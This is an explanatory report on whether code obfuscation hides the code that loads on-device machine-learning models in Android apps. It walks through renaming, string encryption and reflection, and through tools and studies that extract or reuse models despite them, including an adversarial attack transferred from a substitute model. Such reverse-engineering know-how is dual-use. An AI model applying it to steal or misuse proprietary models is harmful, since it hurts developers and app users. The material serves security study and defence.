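# Code obfuscation as a defence for on-device models: how well it hides the code that loads them

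## How a packaged app loads a model, and what an attacker searches for

Code obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Mobile developers use it to protect the logic of their apps, and some now rely on it to protect machine-learning models too. Many phone apps run a trained model on the phone itself (an on-device model) instead of sending the user's data to a server. This keeps the data on the phone, gives faster answers, and lets the feature work offline. But it also puts the model, which may have been expensive to train, on the phone of everyone who installs the app. The app must contain code that finds the model and passes it to the software that runs it. Obfuscation can make this code hard to find, but whether that protects the model depends on how the app is built.

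### The parts of an Android app

Android phones install apps from an APK, a single archive file that the Android Open Source Project defines as containing all of an app's code, resources and assets, and its manifest. Developers may instead publish an App Bundle, but Android Developers' *Application fundamentals* explains that a phone cannot install a bundle, so the app still reaches the phone as an APK. Anyone who has the APK can unpack it. Its assets are ordinary files, and a model is often one of them.

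Developers write most app code in Java or Kotlin, and the build tools compile it to DEX bytecode, which Android's runtime executes. This bytecode is easy to turn back into readable source. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, a 1997 technical report by Collberg, Thomborson and Low, complains that compiled Java retains virtually all the information in the original source, and tools can translate compiled Java into DEX automatically. Unless the developer has taken steps to prevent it, a decompiler recovers the classes and methods with their names.

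The remaining code sits in native libraries, which are `.so` files of machine code, usually compiled from C or C++. These are harder to read. If a library has no symbol information, a disassembler has to infer even where each function begins and ends, and two disassemblers may produce different results. The Java Native Interface (JNI) connects the two kinds of code. A Java class loads a library by name and declares a "native" method, which has no body in Java. The runtime then has to find the matching machine code. A developer can register the function explicitly. Otherwise the runtime looks it up by name. The JNI specification from OpenJDK defines a one-to-one mapping from the name of the Java method to the name of the native function, which begins with `Java_` followed by the class and method names.

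Most developers run models with an inference framework, a library that reads a model file, builds an interpreter for it, sets aside memory for inputs and outputs, and sends each operation to the processor or an accelerator chip. *SoK*, a survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists the usual file formats as .tflite for LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML and .pte for ExecuTorch. The model-loading call is the function call that passes a model file or buffer from the app to the framework. Because many apps share a handful of frameworks, an attacker who has learned to recognise LiteRT in one app knows what to look for in other apps that use it.

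### Three stages, and a card-scanning app

*DeMistify*, by Ren, Zuo and colleagues, divides an app's use of a model into pre-loading, loading and post-loading. In pre-loading, the app looks for the model file and downloads it if it is missing. The app may also have to check a licence if the feature comes from an outside supplier. In loading, the app brings the model into memory. If the model is encrypted, the app can decrypt it before loading or load the encrypted file and decrypt it in post-loading. In post-loading, the app also interprets the model and runs inference, which computes outputs from inputs. Native code usually does the loading and inference, while Java code takes in the input and receives the result.

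An invented shopping app, whose developer has protected nothing, reads payment cards through the camera. Its APK contains the model as an asset, `card_digits.tflite`; a Java class, `com.example.shop.CardScanner`; and a small native library, `libcardscan.so`, which depends on LiteRT's native library. The app loads the model as follows.

1. The user opens the payment screen and the app creates a `CardScanner` object. The Java constructor checks a licence file, finds `card_digits.tflite` among the assets and reads it into an array of bytes.
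2. The constructor passes the array to a native method, `loadModel`.
3. The runtime jumps to the function `Java_com_example_shop_CardScanner_loadModel` in `libcardscan.so`. This function asks JNI for a pointer to the contents of the array. According to Android Developers' *JNI tips*, the runtime may return a pointer to the original bytes or make a copy, so there may now be two copies of the model in memory.
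4. The function hands the pointer and the length of the array to LiteRT. This is the model-loading call. At this moment the whole model lies unencrypted in one stretch of memory, and the two arguments of the call give its address and its size.
5. LiteRT builds its interpreter. From now on the Java code sends each camera frame down through a second native method, `readCard`, and gets the digits of the card number back.

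The licence check and the search for the file are pre-loading, the fifth step is post-loading, and the steps between them are loading. Real apps vary this pattern. In a finance app with a face login that Ren and colleagues analysed, the Java constructor gives native code only a folder name and access to the assets, so the Java side never handles the model's bytes. The app otherwise follows much the same sequence of a licence check, a constructor and a native method.

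### An attacker who owns the phone

The attacker installs the shopping app on his own phone and can then unpack it, decompile it, run it under a debugger, record its calls, copy its memory, or change the code and run it again. Security researchers call this a man-at-the-end attack. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on running apps practical when attackers use their own instrumented devices, but think that attacking another user's live session would require a much stronger assumption.

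No ordinary software protection holds forever against such an attacker. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, states that practical software protection cannot currently prevent attacks completely, and must aim to make an attack cost more than it returns. A successful attack therefore doesn't by itself mean that obfuscation failed. Obfuscation should be judged by how much it raised the cost of the attack, and for which purpose, because the attacker may want any of three things.

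He may want to locate the model-loading call. Obfuscation acts on this goal directly, since the search is a search through code.

He may want to extract the model, that is, get a usable copy of it. He may not need the code for this. In the unprotected shopping app, he can simply copy `card_digits.tflite` out of the archive. If the file is encrypted, he needs either the decryption routine, which is in the code, or the decrypted model, which is in memory. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model extraction, separates attackers who work on the app package from attackers who read the device's memory. The second group assumes that the app needs a plain copy of the model in memory to use it, no matter how many times the developer has encrypted or obfuscated the model. Secure hardware that stops the rest of the phone from reading the model's memory can make that assumption false,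 but code obfuscation does not.

The attacker may instead reuse the model by running the app's own code on inputs he chooses. Encryption and unusual file formats don't prevent this, because the app decrypts and interprets the model itself. He has to know which methods to call, in what order and with what arguments. In the shopping app, that means creating a `CardScanner` and then calling `readCard` with a picture. Obfuscation can again make the code harder to understand, but he only needs to understand the outermost methods, even if the model-loading call stays hidden.

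### The clues

An attacker who does go looking for the loader in the shopping app has five kinds of evidence to work with.

| Clue | What the unprotected shopping app offers |
|---|---|
| Names | `CardScanner`, `loadModel`, and the native function whose name begins with `Java_` |
| Text strings | the file name `card_digits.tflite` in the DEX bytecode; LiteRT's error messages in its native library |
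| Files | an asset with the suffix .tflite; a library file with the framework's name |
| Calls between components | the Java call that loads `libcardscan.so`; the chain from constructor to `loadModel` to LiteRT; the list of other libraries that `libcardscan.so` needs |
| Memory contents | the model in LiteRT's known format, while the scanner is running |

Searching for names and strings alone can identify many apps that use deep learning. For *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2019), Xu, Liu and colleagues built a tool that searched the constant data of native libraries for strings such as `TF_AllocateTensor`, which indicates TensorFlow. It also searched the bytecode for the class and method names of frameworks that exist only in Java. Among 16,500 popular Android apps from September 2018, they identified 211 that used deep learning. For apps without a known framework, they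 searched for general words like "convolution" and "lstm" and removed false matches by hand. Ren and colleagues found a false match of this kind in an earlier keyword tool, which had matched "PatternNode" to "rnn", the abbreviation for a recurrent neural network.

Good engineering practice can also help an attacker. Android Developers advises programmers to keep their JNI code in a small number of "easily identified" source locations, so that it is easier to rework later. This puts the code that connects Java and native code in a few places, where an attacker who has found one connection is likely to find the rest.

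Removing one clue leaves the others in place. Renaming `CardScanner` to `a` doesn't change the asset's suffix, and giving the asset a meaningless name doesn't remove LiteRT's error messages from the library. Even if a developer removes every name and string from the package, the app must still put a readable model into memory before it can read a card.

### Code obfuscation, model encryption and model obfuscation

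Code obfuscation is easily confused with model encryption and model obfuscation. Code obfuscation alters the DEX bytecode or the native libraries, but not the model file, `card_digits.tflite`. Model encryption scrambles the stored file but leaves the code readable, including the routine that gets the key and decrypts the file. Model obfuscation alters the model itself, for instance the names and arrangement of its layers, so that a stolen copy is harder to understand.

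Researchers often write "obfuscated" without specifying what was obfuscated. Xu and colleagues reported that 39.2 per cent of the models they found in 2018 were obfuscated and 19.2 per cent encrypted. Both figures describe model files, so they don't show how many of the developers had obfuscated the code that loads them.

The protections can be combined, and code obfuscation is arguably most useful when the model is encrypted. An attacker can copy a plain model file without understanding the code that loads it, but an encrypted file must be decrypted before use, so the decryption routine and the key become worth hiding.

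### Potency, resilience, stealth and cost

Most writing on obfuscation judges it by criteria from Collberg, Thomborson and Low. Their 1997 report proposed potency, resilience and cost, and their 1998 paper, *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs*, added stealth. The three researchers also defined an obfuscating transformation as one where the new program finishes and produces the same output whenever the original finishes normally. The new program may be slower or larger, and it may do additional things that the user does not notice.

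Potency is the degree to which the change confuses a human reader. If *E(P)* is some measure of the complexity of program *P*, and *P′* is the program after transformation *T*, then

*T*<sub>pot</sub>(*P*) = *E(P′)* / *E(P)* − 1,

and the transformation is potent if the result is above zero. If complexity is simply the number of branches, an obfuscator that takes `loadModel` from 4 branches to 12 has a potency of 2. The formula fits the commonest technique badly. None of the complexity measures that Collberg and colleagues list depends on names, so turning `CardScanner` into `a` scores nothing, and yet they rate the potency of scrambled names well above that of removed formatting, because names tell a reader so much.

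Resilience is how well an obfuscation withstands an automatic deobfuscator. It combines the effort of writing such a tool with the time and memory the tool needs to run. For example, putting junk code in `loadModel` behind the test "if 5 equals 2" increases potency by adding a branch, but it has little resilience because a simple tool can delete the junk code immediately.

Stealth is the degree to which code added by obfuscation blends in with the original code. Collberg and colleagues give the example of a test for whether a 512-bit number is prime. Such a test may defeat every automatic tool, but a human reader would notice it immediately in the code of a card scanner.

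Cost is the extra time and space the program needs. An extra assignment in the `CardScanner` constructor, which runs once, takes almost no time or space. The same assignment inside a loop over every pixel of every camera frame could slow the scanner noticeably.

De Sutter objects, among other things, that these definitions of potency and resilience ignore the attacker's goal. They measure how confusing a program has become and how well it resists being restored to a clear form, but real attackers seldom restore anything and often work around a protection. If an attacker who wants `card_digits.tflite` can copy the file, the potency of the obfuscation of `loadModel` doesn't matter to him. De Sutter also points out that finding code and understanding it are separate goals, and that obfuscation can be useful in stopping an attacker from ruling out the irrelevant parts of a program. Stealth therefore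 matters more for hiding a model-loading call than its late addition to the criteria would suggest, because an unreadable loader is easy to find in an app where everything else is plain.

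## Renaming classes and methods

Identifier renaming is stealthy because the tools apply it to the whole app, so a loader called `a` sits among thousands of other classes with names like `b` and `c`. Most Android developers get renaming from a tool they run mainly to make their app smaller. In Android's early years that tool was ProGuard, which came from ordinary Java programming. According to the software company LogRocket, Google's R8 replaced it in version 3.4.0 of the Android Gradle Plugin, the standard build software.

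R8 shrinks and rewrites an app's code before it renames anything. Android Developers' *Enable app optimization with R8* describes how it starts from entry points such as the screens listed in the manifest, follows every reference from there, and deletes the code it never reaches. It then inlines methods, replacing a call to a method with the method's body, and merges several classes into one. Finally, it shortens the names of classes, methods and fields. Google says R8 shortens names to reduce the size of the DEX file, so any protection is a side effect.

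Version 8.0 of the Android Gradle plugin made R8's more aggressive "full mode" the default, and version 9.1 began moving classes out of their packages into a single unnamed one. An attacker can then no longer tell from a class's package that it came with a particular framework. The developer still has to switch R8 on for the release build. R8 then writes a mapping file, which pairs each new name with the old one so that the developer can read crash reports. The attacker doesn't normally have this file.

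### The card scanner before and after

Here is the class that loads the model in the invented shopping app, without its error handling.

```java
class CardScanner {
    CardScanner(Context context) {
        LicenceChecker.check(context);
        byte[] model = ModelFiles.read(context, "card_digits.tflite");
        loadModel(model);
    }
    native void loadModel(byte[] model);
    native String readCard(byte[] frame);
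}
```

After R8 has processed the app with Google's default rules, a decompiler might recover something like this.

```java
class CardScanner {
    CardScanner(Context context) {
        a.a(context);
        InputStream in = context.getAssets().open("card_digits.tflite");
        loadModel(b.a(in));
    }
    native void loadModel(byte[] bArr);
    native String readCard(byte[] bArr);
}
```

`LicenceChecker` is now `a`. `ModelFiles.read` is gone because R8 replaced the call with the method's contents, an Android call that opens the file and a helper that reads it. But the names of the class, its two native methods and the model file remain, so an attacker who reads this version loses very little information.

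The reason is a keep rule, an instruction that tells R8 to leave certain names or code alone. A keep rule specifies a class and which of its members to preserve, as Android Developers' *Add keep rules* explains. Google's default rules include one that covers every class that declares a native method. It preserves the names of the class, its native methods, and any classes those methods take or return. Without it, the runtime would look for `Java_com_example_shop_CardScanner_loadModel` under some other name and fail to find it.

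The developer can avoid this by choosing meaningless names in the source code, on both the Java and the native side. If he names both the class and the method `a` and puts the class in the unnamed package, the native function becomes `Java_a_a`. The attacker can't learn anything about card scanning from that name, but the prefix still shows that Java code calls the function. The developer can also move the native methods to a small separate class. R8 will then rename `CardScanner`, because it no longer declares any native methods, and leave only the small class's names readable.

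The finance app with a face login, which Ren and colleagues decompiled, is of this second kind. Its middle layer is a class called `b`, and many of its methods have names like `a` and `O`. At the top, a method called `getQuality` still takes in the face image, and at the bottom, the native methods are still called `createJNI` and `processFrameJNI`. The text strings are also intact, including `license.txt`, the folder name `models` and the message "Unable to verify license". An attacker can trace the code from `getQuality` to the native methods without knowing the original name of `b`.

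### Names that must survive

R8 can only rename code that it packages with the app. Android's own classes are already on the phone, so the app has to call them by their real names. *r8 proguard*, a guide for people who analyse apps, shows a renamed network client whose web address and calls to Android's logging class are still readable. In the card scanner, the calls that keep their names include `System.loadLibrary`, which loads `libcardscan.so`, and the call that opens the asset. The two researchers who labelled apps by hand for DeMistify, Ren and colleagues' tool, used `System.loadLibrary` to find which library file held a native function.

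Android also starts some parts of an app by name, such as its screens and background services. The default rules already cover these, and the Android Developers Blog (2025) advises against adding more rules for them.

Calls in the other direction, from native code to Java, cause more trouble because the native code looks up a Java method by its name at run time. R8 does not analyse native code, so it may delete or rename a method that the native code calls. Android Developers' *Keep rule use cases and examples* tells developers to write a keep rule for each such method and for the classes in its signature. The same applies to reflection, where Java code finds a class or method from a text string.

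MediaPipe, Google's framework for building media and machine-learning features, had this problem too. An existing rule preserved the framework's public interfaces but not the methods that implemented them. R8 stripped some of those methods, and the app crashed in a way that ordinary error handling could not catch. The proposed correction, *Fix R8 stripping JNI callback methods causing SIGABRT*, adds rules for every class that implements one of three callback interfaces.

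Libraries often include their own keep rules, which could preserve the names that an attacker searches for. Unplugged hosts an undated copy of LiteRT's rules in an Android source tree, from when the framework was called TensorFlow Lite. They preserve only the `NativeInterpreterWrapper` field that records how long an inference took and anything that the framework's programmers have marked as used by reflection. Under these rules, R8 can rename the `Interpreter` class, through which most Java developers use the framework, unless it carries that mark.

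The default rule for native methods still applies to LiteRT. In one of the apps that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, the native method `createModelWithBuffer` belongs to LiteRT's library. Apps that use LiteRT from Java pass the model into native code through this method. R8 can hide the classes above it in the call chain, but under the default rules it leaves the method's name readable.

Developers often keep more code than they need to, because preserving an entire package is the safest way to stop a crash. The Android Developers Blog warns against such broad rules. It also explains that a rule with an exclamation mark before a package name keeps every class in the app outside that package, though it looks as if it only exempts the package from being kept. A developer who makes this mistake may believe that R8 has renamed the loader when it has renamed almost nothing.

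On an iPhone, the corresponding limit comes from Objective-C, the older of Apple's two main programming languages. An Objective-C program calls a method by sending an object a selector, which is the method's name, and the runtime finds the matching code. The selectors therefore remain in the finished app as text. A renaming tool can change the developer's own selectors, provided it changes them everywhere, but it can't change those in Apple's frameworks. An app that loads a Core ML model through `modelWithContentsOfURL:error:` therefore has to contain that selector.

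### Where renaming works

Renaming is most effective against attackers who search for the standard names of a framework's functions. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) built AdvDroid, an attack tool that depends on such names. They compiled the typical file formats and loading functions of 17 frameworks and searched for them in 62,583 apps collected between May 2020 and October 2021. They found 960 models, 245 of them distinct, in 568 apps.

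An attacker using AdvDroid needs it to find a framework call that runs a model, because the rest of the analysis starts from that call. AdvDroid traces the call's arguments backwards to find the model file and the source of the input, such as the camera. It then traces the result forwards to see what the app does with it, which often reveals the labels that the model assigns. Deng and colleagues checked this by feeding samples to the models. The tool was right about 853 of the 880 input sources it had identified and 509 of 562 output handlers.

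Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their tool, AdvDroid, may find no model-related strings in an obfuscated app's bytecode or among the functions that its native libraries export. AdvDroid extracted models from 241 of 246 unprotected apps but from only 13 of 70 protected ones. The researchers attribute 34 of the 57 failures on protected apps to encryption and 23 to obfuscation that made plain text unrecognisable.

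Those 23 apps are the study's best evidence that obfuscation hinders the search, but they don't isolate the effect of renaming. The passage recommends obscuring the text in stored model files, then describes obfuscation that stopped string matching from finding the loading code, without distinguishing the two. Some of the 23 may have had obfuscated models, obfuscated code or both. Deng and colleagues add that dynamic analysis, which is slower, could still find the code in these apps.

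### Recovering the names

Renaming discards the original names, and without the mapping file no tool can calculate them from the new ones. An attacker can still make a good guess, because the code that loads a model often belongs to a public library, and anyone can download an unrenamed copy and compare the two.

Early library detectors were of little use against renaming because they looked for the names themselves. *Large-scale Third-party Library Detection* found that most detectors relied heavily on Java package names, which obfuscation easily mangles. Zhang, Beresford and Kollmann likewise showed in *LibID* that existing detectors were not robust against ProGuard, which by their count nearly half of all apps used. To withstand renaming, a detector has to compare features that renaming doesn't change, such as which Android functions a class calls, what types its methods take, and how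 classes refer to each other.

If the shopping app used LiteRT's Java classes and R8 had renamed `Interpreter` to `c`, the attacker would look for a class with the same pattern of methods, types and calls as the published `Interpreter`. If he found one, he could restore the original names of the class and its methods, and he would know where the app loads its model. *Deobfuscating third party libraries in Android applications using library detection tools* (Hoekstra, 2021) extends the output of existing detectors so that it can restore the library's names in the app.

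Comparison is harder when the code has been shrunk as well as renamed. The downloaded copy of LiteRT contains all its methods, while the app contains only those it uses. R8 may also have copied some of these methods into their callers or merged two classes, and its newest versions no longer preserve the division into packages. Detection remains imperfect for such reasons. *Towards Enhanced Android Third-Party Library Detection through Runtime-Assisted Static Analysis* (Kaufmann, January 2026) still describes obfuscation and code loaded at run time as obstacles to static tools, and proposes examining the running app as well.

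A second method needs no copy of the library. DeGuard, which Bichsel (2016), in *Statistical deobfuscation of android applications*, presented, predicts names from the way programmers usually name things. It learns from many apps whose names are intact, and treats a renamed app as a network in which some names are known, such as those of Android's functions, and others are missing. If *k* stands for the known parts and *o* for one possible assignment of names to the missing parts, the model gives that assignment the probability

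*P*(*o* | *k*) = exp(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*, *k*)) / *Z*(*k*).

Each *f*<sub>*i*</sub> counts how often a pattern occurs, such as a method with a certain name calling Android's function for opening assets. The weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> reflects how typical that pattern was in the training apps, and *Z*(*k*) makes the probabilities sum to one. DeGuard searches for the assignment with the highest probability. It chooses the names jointly, so a confident guess about one class helps it name the classes around it.

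DeGuard recovered 79.1 per cent of the names that ProGuard had changed in open-source apps, and it predicted which third-party libraries an app contained with 91.3 per cent accuracy. Both figures are from 2016, before R8's full mode and its removal of packages, so they may be too high for an app built today.

The average also combines names from public libraries with names from code written for a single app. Hoekstra points out that DeGuard treats the two alike, although they differ. The names in a popular inference framework probably appear many times in a statistical model's training data, while the name one developer gave to his own fraud-detection class does not appear at all. Renaming is therefore likely to protect the developer's own code better than the framework's, which is where an attacker would look for the model-loading call. More recently, researchers have also used language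 models to recover names.

### DeMistify

Ren and colleagues designed DeMistify to reuse models automatically. It relies mainly on parts of an app that renaming does not change. It works in three stages.

The first stage finds the native libraries that do machine learning. These libraries contain many error messages, log entries and similar strings, which R8 does not change. The researchers extracted 101,387 of these strings from 18 apps with machine learning and 40 without, and labelled 3,171 of them as related to machine learning. They used the labelled strings to train a classifier that classifies strings by meaning rather than by keywords. DeMistify selects a library if the classifier rates more than ten of its strings as related to machine learning with a confidence above 0.8. On 304 apps that the researchers had checked by hand, this stage identified machine-learning apps with 98.4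 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.5 per cent for ModelXRay, an earlier keyword tool.

The second stage works upwards from the library into the Java code. DeMistify lists the functions in the library whose names begin with `Java_`, and does the same for any other libraries that it depends on. These names lead to the Java classes that declare the native methods, and so serve as anchors. The tool then draws a graph of all the classes in the app. The link from class *A* to class *B* has the weight

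*W*(*A*, *B*) = Σ<sub>*m* in *A*</sub> Σ<sub>*n* in *B*</sub> *c*(*m*, *n*),

where *c*(*m*, *n*) is the number of calls to method *n* in the code of method *m*. Classes that work on the same task tend to call each other often. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks divides the graph into clusters, and DeMistify takes the cluster that contains the anchors.

Within that cluster it looks for boundary functions, the outermost functions that make the feature run. No function inside the cluster calls a boundary function, but at least one function from another cluster does. In the finance app, the boundary functions are `getQuality` and the constructor that checks the licence, which correspond to `readCard` and the `CardScanner` constructor in the shopping app. The attacker doesn't need to defeat the licence check, because the constructor performs it with the app's own licence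 file.

The third stage calls the boundary functions. DeMistify follows the app's control flow to find the order in which they run, and traces each argument back to its origin. Some arguments are constants. Others come from outside the app through one of 11 Android functions, such as the one that delivers a picture from the camera. For these, the attacker supplies his own input. Most arguments, 15,304 of 19,051, are the results of other methods, which the tool must call first. It then generates a script that makes these calls inside the running app through dynamic instrumentation. Generating a script took about 63 seconds on average.

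No stage depends on a class's original name. Inlining and merging could still disturb the clusters, since they change which class calls which. Full mode was not yet R8's default in September 2021, when Ren and colleagues ranked the apps by installs, so their results provide little evidence about its effect.

### Results for renamed and other apps

Ren and colleagues began with 427,471 free apps from Google Play, identified 2,207 that used on-device machine learning, and tested DeMistify on 1,511 of those. They counted a reuse as successful only if it gave the same result as the app. "Custom format" in the table means that common frameworks could not read the model file.

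| Group of apps | Tested | Reused | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,511 | 1,250 | 82.73% |
| Renamed | 821 | 726 | 88.43% |
| Not renamed | 690 | 524 | 75.94% |
| Models in a custom format | 1,025 | 940 | 91.71% |
| Plain models | 401 | 274 | 68.33% |
| Encrypted models | 85 | 38 | 44.71% |

The published figures contain two small errors. The successes by model format add up to 1,252 instead of 1,250. Also, in the paper's introduction, the 821 apps and the 88.43 per cent rate refer to custom model formats, but in the results table and the text beside it they refer to renamed apps. The table is almost certainly right, because 821 and 690 add up to the 1,511 apps tested and custom formats have a separate entry in it.

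A successful reuse can be very useful to an attacker. About 90 per cent of the reusable apps returned detailed output, such as coordinates and probabilities, and an attacker can collect as much of it as they like. In one case the researchers used a face-analysis app to label up to 24,000 pictures, trained a substitute model on the labels, and then altered pictures to fool the substitute. When the substitute was trained on 3,000 pictures, 11 per cent of the altered pictures also fooled the original model. With 24,000 training pictures, 42 per cent did.

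Ren and colleagues conclude that DeMistify is highly resilient to code obfuscation. The tool's design makes this believable for ordinary renaming, and its 726 successes in renamed apps are hard to explain otherwise. Surprisingly, the table also seems to show that renaming makes an app easier to attack. The gap between the two groups is 12.5 percentage points. If the apps were independent, that would be more than six standard errors, far too large a gap to be due to chance.

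The comparison is observational, however. Developers chose whether to use renaming, and those who did may have differed in other ways that affected the result.

Model format is one possible explanation for the gap between renamed apps and the rest. DeMistify succeeded with 91.71 per cent of the apps that had custom formats and 64.2 per cent of the others. Even if renaming had no effect and success depended only on whether the format was custom, the observed gap would appear if about 88 per cent of the renamed apps and 43 per cent of the rest used custom formats. These shares are consistent with the overall total of 1,025. Ren and colleagues don't break down their results by renaming and format together, so the shares are hypothetical, but they are plausible. Developers who buy a commercial face-recognition kit with its own model format may also be more likely to switch on R8.

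Such kits, known as SDKs, are a second candidate. The researchers counted 118 of them in the 1,511 apps, and 20 appeared in more than three apps. If DeMistify can handle one popular SDK, it will probably succeed in most of the apps that contain it, and each will appear in the table as a separate success. Failures can repeat in the same way. Of the 50 prominent failures the researchers examined, five came from a single SDK provider with an unusual design. The apps are therefore not independent, and the standard error understates the real uncertainty.

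It is also unclear how many of the 821 apps had a renamed loader. Ren and colleagues used a public detector that classifies a whole app as renamed when the proportion of short class names reaches a threshold. In a shopping app, R8 may have renamed thousands of classes while a keep rule preserved every name in the SDK that reads the cards. That app would count as renamed in the table, although its loading code is as readable as before.

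The selection of the apps may have mattered most. Before the test, one of the researchers inspected, installed and ran all 2,207 apps, and the team dropped 696 because their code was garbled, they crashed, or he could find no relevant feature. The paper does not give the number for each reason. Many of the 696 may have had no machine-learning feature to reuse, so dropping those was reasonable. Dropping apps for garbled code is harder to justify, because obfuscation can cause it. Some obfuscators replace names with strange symbols instead of short letters, and Ren and colleagues report that their analysis tools could not handle certain special symbols. Seven of the 50 failures they examined also had garbled code. If only 135 of the 696 dropped apps were renamed apps on which DeMistify would have failed, the success rate for renamed apps would fall to that of the others.

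The researchers also excluded apps hardened so heavily that common tools could not unpack them. This leaves out the developers who tried hardest to protect their code.

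## Encrypted strings, reflection and packed code

Renaming leaves an app's text strings readable, the calls between its methods intact, and all of its code inside the package. Commercial obfuscators can also encrypt the strings, replace direct calls with reflective ones, and pack the code so that it is readable only while the app runs. But the phone can't run the app without the real strings, methods and bytecode, so the app has to restore them at some point. An attacker can wait for that point or trigger it.

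Most of the tools that do this were built to analyse malware and were tested on malware or general apps. None of those tests covered code that loads models, so the tools' success rates don't carry over directly to the search for a model-loading call.

### Encrypted strings

A string obfuscator encrypts an app's text strings at build time and adds a method that decrypts each one just before use. With its strings encrypted and its helper classes renamed, the card scanner's constructor might look like this.

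```java
CardScanner(Context context) {
    a.a(context);
    InputStream in = context.getAssets().open(d.a("KCo5LxQvIiwiPzhlPy0nIj8u"));
    loadModel(b.a(in));
}
```

The obfuscator encrypted each byte of the string `card_digits.tflite` with the key 75 using exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For example, the letter "c" has the code 99, and 99 XOR 75 is 40. The method `d.a` applies the same key again, which restores the original code, since 40 XOR 75 is 99. The obfuscator also wrote the encrypted bytes as printable characters.

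A static analyser finds a call that opens an asset, but not the asset's name, and a search of the bytecode for "tflite" finds nothing. The asset keeps its name, and the first stage of DeMistify would still work unless the developer has also obfuscated LiteRT's native library. The attacker loses the link between the model file and the class that opens it, but can recover it when the app runs, because `d.a` has to pass the true name to Android.

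*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Glanz, Reif and colleagues, 2020) identified 21 string-obfuscation schemes, ranging from simple encodings to the AES cipher, in 236 advertising libraries. Several obstruct tools that call the decryption method by itself. In one scheme, the key depends partly on the names of the class and method that asked for the string, so the same call from anywhere else returns nonsense. Other schemes compute the key when a class is first loaded, or store the encrypted text as an array of bytes, which a search for strings will miss.

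Glanz and colleagues' own tool, StringHound, runs the decryption code without running the app. Two classifiers first pick out strings that look encrypted and methods whose mix of instructions resembles that of known decryption methods. StringHound then works backwards from where the app uses the string, collecting the instructions that affect the string's value into a program slice. The slice leaves out any condition that could stop the app from reaching the string. StringHound puts the slice back into its original method, so that a key based on the class and method names is still correct, and runs it on an ordinary computer. For the card scanner, the slice would contain little more than the encrypted text and the call to `d.a`.

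The researchers tested StringHound and four other freely available tools on 1,000 open-source apps that they had obfuscated with the 21 schemes, measuring how many of the original strings each tool recovered.

| Tool | Apps processed without error | Strings recovered |
|---|---|---|
| StringHound | 100% | 73.9% |
| Dex-Oracle | 100% | 2.5% |
| JMD | 94% | 0.01% |
| DEX2JAR | 30% | 0% |
| Simplify | 0% | 0% |

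The comparison favours StringHound because its designers had already studied the same 21 schemes. Its classifiers were tested on new apps, but not on new schemes. The other tools mostly failed because they relied on narrow assumptions, for example that a decryption method always takes the same kinds of argument. StringHound might do much worse against a scheme its designers had never seen.

StringHound can't decrypt a string if the app downloads the key, if the class that contains the string is itself encrypted, or if native code does the decrypting. Native code is a problem because StringHound runs on a desktop processor, and most apps don't include native libraries for one. Moving `d.a` into `libcardscan.so` would therefore defeat it.

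Encrypted strings are common, but often the app's developer didn't put them there. Glanz and colleagues found them in 76 per cent of 100,000 apps. Among the 500 most popular apps, advertising libraries contained about 64 per cent of the encrypted strings and the apps' own code 26 per cent. An app can therefore count as having encrypted strings even if the code that loads its model has none.

### Reflective calls

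String encryption has no effect on the line `loadModel(b.a(in))`, because the method name in a direct call is not a string. Reflection looks up the method by a name stored as a string, which the obfuscator can then encrypt.

```java
Method m = CardScanner.class.getDeclaredMethod(d.a("JyQqLwYkLy4n"), byte[].class);
m.invoke(this, b.a(in));
```

Many static analysers build a call graph, a diagram with a point for each method and an arrow from each caller to the method it calls. In this version, an analyser can draw an arrow from the constructor to `invoke`, the general function for reflective calls, but it finds no direct call from the constructor to `loadModel`. `loadModel`, which passes the model to native code, now seems to have no callers, and an analyser may ignore it as dead code. Reflection should also make it harder for DeMistify to group classes, because it does so by counting the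 direct calls between them.

The declaration of `loadModel` still has its original name, however, so an attacker can find it without the call graph by listing the app's native methods. The list won't show when the app calls the method or with what arguments. Using reflection doesn't make an app stand out much either. *AndroZoo++* (2017), which describes a large collection of Android apps and the research based on it, notes that many developers use reflection for legitimate purposes, such as supporting older versions of Android.

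If the developer has used reflection but left the name as plain text, a static tool such as DroidRA can restore the missing arrow in the call graph. *AndroZoo++* explains that DroidRA treats reflection as a problem of tracing constant strings. A solver works out which strings can reach each reflective call, and these identify the class and method that the app will use. DroidRA then adds this information to the app's code, where other analysers can use it. But `"JyQqLwYkLy4n"` becomes `loadModel` only after `d.a` has run, and a solver that understands ordinary string operations, such as joining two strings, usually can't work out the result of an arbitrary decryption routine.

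*Harvesting Runtime Values in Android Applications That Feature Anti-Analysis Techniques* (Rasthofer, Arzt and colleagues, 2016) presents Harvester, a tool that gets round this by executing part of the app. The analyst chooses a logging point ⟨*v*, *s*⟩, where *v* is a variable and *s* is a statement at which the program can use it. Harvester then tries to find every value that *v* can have at *s*. If an attacker interested in the card scanner chose the name that the constructor passes to `getDeclaredMethod`, Harvester would proceed as follows.

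1. It computes a slice backwards from the logging point, much as StringHound does.
2. It removes any check that would stop the code from running, such as a test for an emulator. If another condition depends on the phone, for example on its country setting, Harvester replaces the condition with a switch.
3. It builds a new app that contains only the slices, and runs it on a phone or emulator. With *n* switches there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to try, but the slices in the study had only 0.21 switches on average.
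4. It writes the method names it has found into the original app as direct calls. If this uncovers further reflective calls, it starts again.

Since the slices run on Android, they can also call the app's native code. Harvester can therefore still recover the decrypted string if a developer moves `d.a` into `libcardscan.so`, as long as the string returns to the Java side. However, the logging point must be in the DEX bytecode. Harvester could recover the names `loadModel` and `card_digits.tflite`, but it could not log values at LiteRT's native model-loading call. It also misses values computed in one app component, such as a screen, and used in another.

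Rasthofer and colleagues ran Harvester on 16,799 malware samples, which took about two and a half minutes each. Their main success rate comes from 12 samples, which they chose for their difficulty and checked by hand. Harvester found a value for 745 of the 860 logging points in these samples, or 86.6 per cent. It also read plain constants at another 56 points, so it missed only 59.

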